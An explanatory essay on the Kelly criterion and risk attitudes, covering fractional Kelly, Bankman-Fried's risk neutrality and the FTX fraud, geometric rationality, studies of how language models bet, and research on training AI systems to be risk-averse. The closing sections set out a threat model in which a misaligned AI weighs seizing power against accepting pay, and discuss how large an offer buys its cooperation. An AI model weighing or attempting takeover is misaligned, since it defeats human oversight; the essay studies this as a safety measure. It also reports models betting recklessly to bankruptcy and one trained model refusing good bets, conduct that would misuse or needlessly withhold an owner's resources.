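Baker and McHale found that shrunken stakes beat raw Kelly stakes both in simulations and on tennis betting data. *Modified Kelly Criteria*, a paper on sports wagering, also arrives at smaller stakes in the cases it covers, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on how one measures the loss from an error.

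SimonM's second correction accounts for what the other side of the bet knows. Before the 2020 US presidential election, betting markets gave Joe Biden about a 60% chance, while the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him about 90%. A bettor who fully trusted FiveThirtyEight should have staked 75% of her wealth by Kelly's formula. If she thought the market price reflected as much information as the forecast, but different information, she might have averaged the two and put Biden's chance at 75%. Her Kelly stake would then have been 37.5%, half as much. In general, if she gives her own estimate a weight α and the market's 1 − α, she should stake α times the original Kelly amount, which is zero if she has no information that the market price doesn't already reflect.

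### Is a smaller bet still full Kelly?

Demski replied in the comments on *Never go full Kelly* that a bettor who averages her estimate with the market's is betting full Kelly on a better estimate. SimonM agreed and said he should have made that clearer.

Demski and SimonM didn't settle their disagreement about the first correction. Demski argued that uncertainty about a probability can't matter for a single bet, because the probability already includes it. SimonM answered that a bettor's estimates can be calibrated and still be wrong in individual cases. The things she calls 60% likely may happen 60% of the time, but she overestimates some and underestimates others, and the overestimates cost her more. His example was a coin whose bias she knows nothing about. Her estimate is 50%, but he didn't think she should bet on it at all. Demski thought the real reason to refuse such bets was that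 the other side might know more, which is the second correction.

If the estimates are calibrated, Demski is right. Suppose half the coins a bettor rates at 60% land heads 55% of the time and the other half 65%. Her expected log wealth depends only on the average, which is 60%, so her best stake is 20%. Baker and McHale's calculation is about a different situation. It holds the true edge fixed and averages over the estimates the bettor might have made, whereas she has one estimate and has to guess the edge. If most of the edges she thinks she has found are smaller than they look, her estimates are not calibrated, and she should shrink the estimated edges toward zero before using the formula. She then has no reason to reduce the stake again.

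Demski added that full Kelly still seemed too high to him in some sense, and that he objected only to this argument for betting less. Someone can accept his objection and still prefer fractional Kelly as a matter of taste. In practice, the advice to bet less also still applies to the many people who put raw estimates into the formula.

### Counting future earnings

*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* (2026), a LessWrong post, starts from log utility and argues for much larger bets than most people would make. In its example, a rich eccentric offers to flip two fair coins and accept a bet of any size, at even money, that at least one will land tails. The bettor has a 75% chance of winning, so the Kelly stake is 0.75 − 0.25, or 50% of wealth.

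A person with $100,000 in savings would therefore bet $50,000. But if she loses, she will still have her future earnings. If these are worth $20,000 today, her total wealth is $120,000, and she should bet half of that, $60,000, which is 60% of her savings. If they are worth as much as her savings, she should bet all her savings.

The post compares keeping $10,000 for certain with a coin flip between $100 and $1 million. Log utility values these equally if the money is all a person will ever have. If she also expects to earn $500,000, the flip is worth about $366,000 in cash to her.

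Despite the title, this is still Kelly's rule, applied to a larger bankroll. The post's author agreed in the comments that he wouldn't go all in if he were betting his future earnings along with his savings. One commenter said the argument works better for a single bet than for a series, which seems right, because someone who loses all her savings can't stake next year's salary on the next good bet. The author also conceded that most people have no edge in financial markets, and recommended boldness mainly in things like asking for a higher salary, where nobody is trying to profit from their mistakes.

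### Bankman-Fried's trillion dollars

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, and planned to give his fortune away. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In a Twitter thread of 10 December 2020, quoted in *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022), he considered a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. He noted that someone with $100,000 would bet about $10,000 under the Kelly criterion. He thought this reasonable in many cases, but said he would probably bet about $50,000 himself, because his utility was closer to linear than logarithmic.

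His reasoning resembles the argument about future earnings. The problems he wanted to solve would cost trillions of dollars, so he proposed maximizing the expected logarithm of W + $1 trillion, where W is one's own wealth. As long as W is far below $1 trillion, this logarithm is almost a straight line, so maximizing its expected value is almost the same as maximizing expected wealth.

By that function, however, he should have bet the whole $100,000, not just the $50,000 in his example. A person with constant relative risk aversion would stake $50,000 if her η were about 0.76, which is closer to log utility (1) than to linear utility (0). Tom, with his square-root utility, would stake about 99%. Bankman-Fried's stake was still far bolder than Haghani and White expect of most affluent people. They guess that such people would invest between 0.1% and 1% of their wealth for a 1% chance of a 10,000-fold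 payoff, where full Kelly is just under 1%.

### Staking the Earth

In a 2022 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about stakes larger than money. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk neutral about social welfare. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the Earths wouldn't interact, since people from the first might have settled the second anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know the offer was real, but accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that the game would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

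The chance that anything survives n rounds is 0.51ⁿ. If anything does, there are 2ⁿ Earths, so the expected number is 1.02ⁿ. After ten rounds, there is one chance in 840 of having 1,024 Earths, and the expected number is 1.22. After 100 rounds, the expected number is about 7.2, but the chance of survival is about 6 in 10³⁰.

Each additional round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, so a risk-neutral player always prefers one more round to stopping. But if she never stops, she loses everything with probability one, so playing forever is worse than any plan to stop after a fixed number of rounds.

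A person with log utility would refuse even the first round, and so would Tom. Among people with constant relative risk aversion, only those with η below about 0.03 would accept. Bankman-Fried's answers about the Earth and about the $100,000 therefore can't come from the same utility function, but they don't have to, because one question is about welfare and the other is about money. Someone can be risk neutral about the good she does and still be cautious with her money if each additional dollar does less good than the last.

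### When does a donor's second billion do as much good as the first?

Bankman-Fried believed that even after a donor had given away a very large sum, extra dollars would do about as much good as earlier ones. In an April 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to effective altruists, he guessed that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for the money. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for a selfish person but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

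Constantin replied in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that expensive goals are not enough to make returns constant. A few thousand dollars for malaria nets may do twice as much good as half that sum. But a donor with a billion dollars has to fund many different projects, and a sensible donor funds the best ones first. Bankman-Fried's own foundation supported many small organizations, few of which could have used unlimited money to do more of the same.

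Constantin also accused him of misunderstanding Kelly's formula, which she derived from repeated betting rather than from log utility. This criticism is weaker because, as Demski had argued, someone whose utility is linear should bet everything no matter how many times they bet.

Wiblin changed his position in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* (2022), written after FTX collapsed. He had called it "totally rational" for a donor to prefer a 10% chance of $15 billion to a certain $1 billion, but now leaned toward taking the $1 billion. In the niche fields that Bankman-Fried cared about most, a foundation with $15 billion would have multiplied total funding by two to five, and its last grants would probably have done less than half as much good per dollar as its first. Wiblin would still choose a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million, because $15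 million would barely change total funding.

The commenter Misha defended the larger gamble. He argued that the certain $1 billion is better only if the value of an extra dollar falls to roughly a third of what it was as donors add $15 billion, and he doubted that it would fall that far.

Much of this disagreement depends on how much money other donors will provide. If the good a cause does grows with the logarithm of its total funding, as Wiblin thought likely for neglected problems, the gamble is better than the certain $1 billion only if others will provide more than about $11.5 billion. Wiblin's estimate implies other funding of between about $4 billion and $15 billion, so either option could be better. Misha pointed to the whole effective altruism movement, which had about $20 billion after the crash, but that money was for many causes.

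This also shows why Bankman-Fried was wrong to use a trillion dollars in his calculation. He should have used the amount that others would actually spend on the problems he wanted to solve. His fortune had reached about $20 billion, and 80,000 Hours described him as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects. He was no longer a small donor to a large cause, so he had much less reason to be risk neutral than when he had $100,000.

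Small donors can also be too bold if they all take the same risks. *Against much financial risk tolerance* (2023) argues that providing a small share of a cause's funding justifies more risk only to the extent that a donor's fortunes don't rise and fall with those of other donors. By this argument, a startup is a better gamble for a donor than a large stake in the stock market. A commenter objected that donors should still take more risk than ordinary investors, because stock prices have little to do with the needs of very poor people and donors can always find another person to help. Neither side had a good estimate of how strong these effects are.

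### The risks and the fraud

FTX collapsed in November 2022 because it couldn't return its customers' deposits. Molly White writes in *Annotated*, a commentary on Bankman-Fried's account of the collapse, that FTX had lent billions of dollars of customers' assets to Alameda. A backdoor in FTX's software, added on Bankman-Fried's instructions, let Alameda borrow up to $65 billion.

At Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023, Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he had told her he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good. His answer to Cowen was therefore probably sincere. She also testified that he had directed her to repay Alameda's lenders with FTX customers' money, and that he rejected the usual utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing. Bankman-Fried denied defrauding anyone, but the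 jury convicted him, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. That month Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, reprinted their exchange as *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024).

Risk neutrality may explain why Sam Bankman-Fried kept making huge bets, but not why he made them with other people's money. Haghani and White note that having no risk aversion about one's own wealth is a valid, if very unusual, preference, and that it would probably have ruined him even without fraud. Maximizing expected value doesn't excuse the fraud either. In Wiblin's hypothetical, the worst a donor can do is give nothing. A gambler who stakes his customers' deposits can also lose their money and damage the causes he meant to help, and a risk-neutral calculation has to subtract both harms.

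## Should log maximization guide rational agents, including AI systems?

Demski held that arguments for Kelly's rule work only if they assume log utility somewhere. In November 2022, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, began a series of LessWrong posts containing an apparent exception, an argument that uses neither log utility nor a long run of bets. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) groups Kelly betting with several other methods that maximize a geometric expectation.

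Instead of weighting the outcomes and adding them up, a geometric expectation raises each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. For a bettor who stakes $20 of her $100 on the 60% coin, it is

120^0.6 × 80^0.4 = $102.03,

which is also her certainty equivalent if she has log utility. The logarithm of the geometric expectation is the expected logarithm, so whatever maximizes one maximizes the other.

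### Heads-self and tails-self

In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, a post in the series, Garrabrant imagines closing his eyes while someone tosses the 60% coin. He might open them to see heads or tails, and both possible selves have a stake in his bet. The self who sees heads is 1.5 times as likely to exist as the other, so a dollar given to him adds 1.5 times as much to expected wealth. Maximizing expected wealth therefore means giving him all the money.

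Garrabrant suggests treating the $100 as belonging to both selves, in proportion to their probabilities. Heads-self gets $60 and bets it on heads, while tails-self gets $40 and bets it on tails. The tails bet cancels $40 of the heads bet, which leaves $20 on heads, the full Kelly stake. Kelly's racetrack gambler also spread his money in proportion to his probabilities, and Garrabrant adds a reason to do so on a single bet.

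The method also gives a group the same bet as its members combined. Suppose a friend with another $100 thinks the coin has a 90% chance of landing tails. She bets $80 on tails, which, combined with the first person's $20 on heads, makes a net bet of $60 on tails. A third person with $200, who thinks the two are equally likely to be right, puts the chance of tails at 65% and also bets $60 on it. If the coin lands heads, the first two have $120 and $20. By Bayes's rule, heads favors the first person's theory over the second's by the same six-to-one ratio, and on the next toss the third person's bet again matches their combined bet. If everyone instead staked everything on the likelier side, the first two bets would cancel and the third person would put $200 on tails.

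Half Kelly fits this picture too, since it amounts to splitting the bettor's money evenly between her own opinion and the market's. Bayes's rule would shift money toward her opinion as she won. If she restores the even split after every toss, she keeps betting half Kelly, which Garrabrant thinks is reasonable for someone who doesn't fully trust her own updating.

When a bookmaker takes a cut, betting on both sides wastes money. If a winning dollar earns 95 cents, the selves' separate bets leave $117 after heads and $78 after tails. A single $20 bet on heads would leave $119 and $80, which is better for both. Garrabrant has the selves agree on one bet by Nash bargaining, a method for dividing the gains from cooperation. It picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' utilities, each measured from a zero point and raised to the power of that party's weight. Here the weights are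 0.6 and 0.4, utility is money, and the zero point is having no money, so the selves maximize the geometric expectation of wealth. They agree to bet $17.89 on heads, the Kelly stake at these odds.

Thompson sampling follows the same pattern. It is a rule for choosing among options of uncertain quality, such as slot machines, while still learning about them. The player picks each machine with a probability equal to her probability that it is the best one. Suppose there are two machines, each with an advocate who wants only to see it chosen, and the advocates are weighted by the player's probabilities that their machines are best, 0.6 and 0.4. If a is the chance of picking the first machine, then a^0.6 × (1 − a)^0.4 is largest when a is 0.6, the same chance that Thompson sampling gives. The player picks at random because she has to choose one machine, whereas a bettor can back both sides of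 a coin at once.

### Is it fair to tails-self?

This argument applies to a single toss, so Samuelson's point about games that end doesn't affect it. Its weak step is the claim that a bettor's possible selves own shares of her money. A risk-neutral bettor can reply that she already gave the self who sees tails a weight of 40% when she calculated her expected wealth. Garrabrant answers that she can't move money from the one world where every toss landed heads to all the others, so almost all her future selves end up broke. But a bettor whose utility really is linear in wealth has already accepted that outcome.

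The argument also overrides other people's utility functions. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, and a product of square roots is largest where the product of the wealths is largest, so his selves would agree to invest as Dick does, although Tom himself would rather not. Harriet's utility at zero wealth is minus infinity, so her selves have no zero point to bargain from. Garrabrant finds that if a person's utility is the logarithm of one dollar plus her wealth, her selves would maximize roughly the logarithm of a logarithm and bet less than Kelly. He isn't sure he endorses that. The argument gives people without Dick's utility function a reason to bet like him, but only if they care more about fairness among their possible selves than about their own expected utility.

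The choice of zero point matters even when only money is involved. If the selves facing the bookmaker's cut measure their gains from the $117 and $78 that their separate bets would leave them, they agree on $20.36 instead of $17.89. A bettor who counts only the money above the $50 she needs for rent would stake $10 on the original coin instead of $20. Counting future earnings as wealth lowers the zero point and increases the stake. Garrabrant acknowledged that he had no unified theory and no general account of where zero points come from.

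A bargain between groups also usually differs from a single bargain among all their members. When two teams bargain internally and then with each other, each team subtracts what it could get alone from the product of its members' gains. With three or more parties, it isn't clear what each would get if talks failed, because some of them could leave together. Both problems were still open in late 2025.

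### Alice, Bob and the independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if she were maximizing expected utility. *On The Independence Axiom* describes completeness, transitivity and continuity as relatively uncontroversial. The fourth axiom, independence, requires that if she prefers B to A, she also prefers a gamble between B and C to a gamble between A and C, provided the chance of C is the same in both. A Kelly bettor who never risks ruin satisfies all four axioms because she is maximizing expected log wealth.

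Garrabrant rejects independence for a different kind of case, in which each party takes an ordinary expectation of utility and the group then takes a geometric expectation over the parties. In his example, a married couple has to choose a city. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California that he would love. These utilities, with equal weights, fit the story:

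| | Alice | Bob | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 2.45 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 4.44 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 4.15 |

California is worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob. Without the job, the couple chooses Boston. With a chance of the job, they plan on Atlanta if it falls through, because Bob already does so well in expectation that it seems fair to favor Alice. When California is not an option, they also violate expected-utility theory by preferring a one-in-four chance of Atlanta, with Boston otherwise, to either city for certain.

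The usual objection is that a bookmaker could exploit Alice and Bob. Once the California job falls through, he could offer to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant says they would refuse and stick to the plan, which was fair across all the ways things might have gone. Refusing protects them from the bookmaker, but it means that two couples with the same tastes and the same remaining options should move to different cities if one couple once had a chance at a job in California. Bob could also offer Alice compensation, which might leave both of them better off than the plan does, but Garrabrant assumes they have no efficient way to do this. The dispute is about combining different people's utilities or one person's conflicting aims, so a bettor who only wants money can follow Kelly without taking a side.

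### Whose money is the agent betting?

An AI agent with linear utility would accept any bet with a positive expected value. An agent with a concave utility function, under which each extra dollar is worth less than the last, would sometimes prefer a smaller sure gain. If the agent is betting for someone else, that person's wealth should determine its stakes.

Suppose a company with $100 million and log utility gives an agent $1,000 to bet on the 60% coin. An agent that treated this budget as its whole wealth would stake $200. The company should want it to stake all $1,000, because the expected gain is $200 and the risk reduces the certainty equivalent by only about half a cent.

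Now suppose 50,000 copies of the agent each bet $1,000. If they bet on separate coins, the company expects to gain $10 million, with a standard deviation of only about $220,000. If they all bet on the same coin, half the company's wealth depends on one toss. The certainty equivalent is then $96.7 million, so the company should refuse. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their bets may be correlated even when they look separate.

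An agent's budget can also distort its choices. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* analyzes agents that have to stop when their resources run out. Such agents can become more cautious or more reckless than the people they work for would want.

### How language models bet

Language models differ in their attitudes to risk. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 120 people a gambling task from psychology. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player stakes a share of her points on the color of the box that holds it. With a 6:4 split between the colors, people staked about 25% of their points, and they staked much more as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the split, while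 Gemini 1.5 Pro usually staked less than 30%.

If a winning bet paid even money, the full Kelly stake would be 20% of the bankroll at 6:4 and 80% at 9:1. People were therefore much closer to the Kelly stake than o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 when the odds were poor, though those two models earned the highest scores. Their large stakes make sense if only expected points matter, but would be dangerous with an owner's savings.

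Some models also bet when they shouldn't bet at all. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, play a slot machine, starting with $100. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time. Each dollar bet therefore lost 10 cents on average, so the Kelly stake was zero. When every bet was $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of its games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%.

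Larger maximum bets don't fully explain the difference. Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to choose one stake and keep it, but in 85% when it could choose its stake each round under the same $70 cap. Part of this gap arose because the model often didn't start betting when its stake was fixed. In a related investment game, prompts that asked the models to set their own profit goals increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models often raised these goals as they played.

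*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more stable differences among six newer models playing poker. Against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 chose to play about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models played between 18% and 23%. Four of the six kept their style against mixed opponents, while GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already the most cautious, became even more cautious. Most models played fewer hands when the forced bets rose, but Gemini barely changed. However, a model may also play too many hands because it overrates its cards, so poker isn't a clean test of risk attitudes.

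Prompts can greatly change a model's attitude to risk. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a 13-question survey of risk tolerance. It scored 23 with a neutral prompt, 45 with one that encouraged risk, and 16 with one that encouraged caution. Further training changed models' attitudes more reliably than prompts did. The researchers also fitted many kinds of utility function to six small models' choices between gambles. The best fit predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60% of those of a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, which is not much better than guessing. It may be a mistake to describe such a model as having any utility function.

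### Which attitude should developers build in?

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about the resources they control. They consider an AI that has goals its developers didn't intend and can either work for pay or try to seize power. If its utility is linear in resources and it thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, only an offer of more than half the universe's resources would make it cooperate. If extra resources quickly lose their value to it, a small payment could be enough.

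They do not recommend log utility, which has no upper limit. Suppose an AI with log utility has $100. Rebelling gives it an even chance of raising that to $1 quadrillion, and it keeps the $100 if it fails. The geometric expectation is about $316 million, so a certain payment of that size would buy its cooperation. But if the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise, humans have to offer about $556 trillion. A larger prize for rebellion would require a still larger offer.

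Thornley and MacAskill prefer constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which an agent accepts the same dollar gambles however rich it is. Its utility for wealth w is

1 − e^(−αw),

which never exceeds 1. With α = 0.01 per dollar, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to the agent. It would also rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of any fortune whatsoever. At a 10% discount rate, $394 now is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day.

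CARA is practical for training because developers can work out the right choice without knowing how much wealth the AI thinks it has. It also meets the strict condition of Samuelson's theorem about his lunch colleague, so a CARA agent has no reason to take more risk when it will face the same choice many times or when many copies of it face that choice.

An agent this cautious would be a poor investor if it treated its owner's money as its own. Thornley and MacAskill propose giving it bonuses that reward the risks its owner wants, as hedge funds do with traders. They accept that the plan fails if the AI is more confident of taking over than of receiving its pay. They also warn against giving CARA to an AI whose only goal is human welfare. Because the utility function has no lower limit, such an AI might do something drastic to avoid a tiny risk of disaster.

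One might object that developers who can reliably instill a risk attitude could instill good goals instead. Thornley and MacAskill reply that risk aversion is an easier target, because anyone can calculate the right choice between two gambles and many degrees of caution would be safe enough. That is plausible for gambles with stated odds, but it is much less certain that caution learned on small bets would persist when an AI has a real chance to seize power, and developers can't safely offer that chance in training.

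Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested a hypothetical version of this problem. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with small prizes, then tested it on gambles with astronomically large ones. It chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training on worked answers. That is a large change, but a failure rate of about 30% is still too high for a safeguard against rebellion.

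In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to act out a written description of a risk-averse character, instead of training them on sample gambles. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the choice CARA recommends 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on sample gambles. For the two Gemma models, sample gambles worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down good bets on every question that tested for this.

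All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. That could be a problem for Thornley and MacAskill's plan, which would delay payment for work that humans can't yet evaluate, such as research on aligning AI. An AI that cares less about later rewards would need to be promised a larger one, or might not wait at all.
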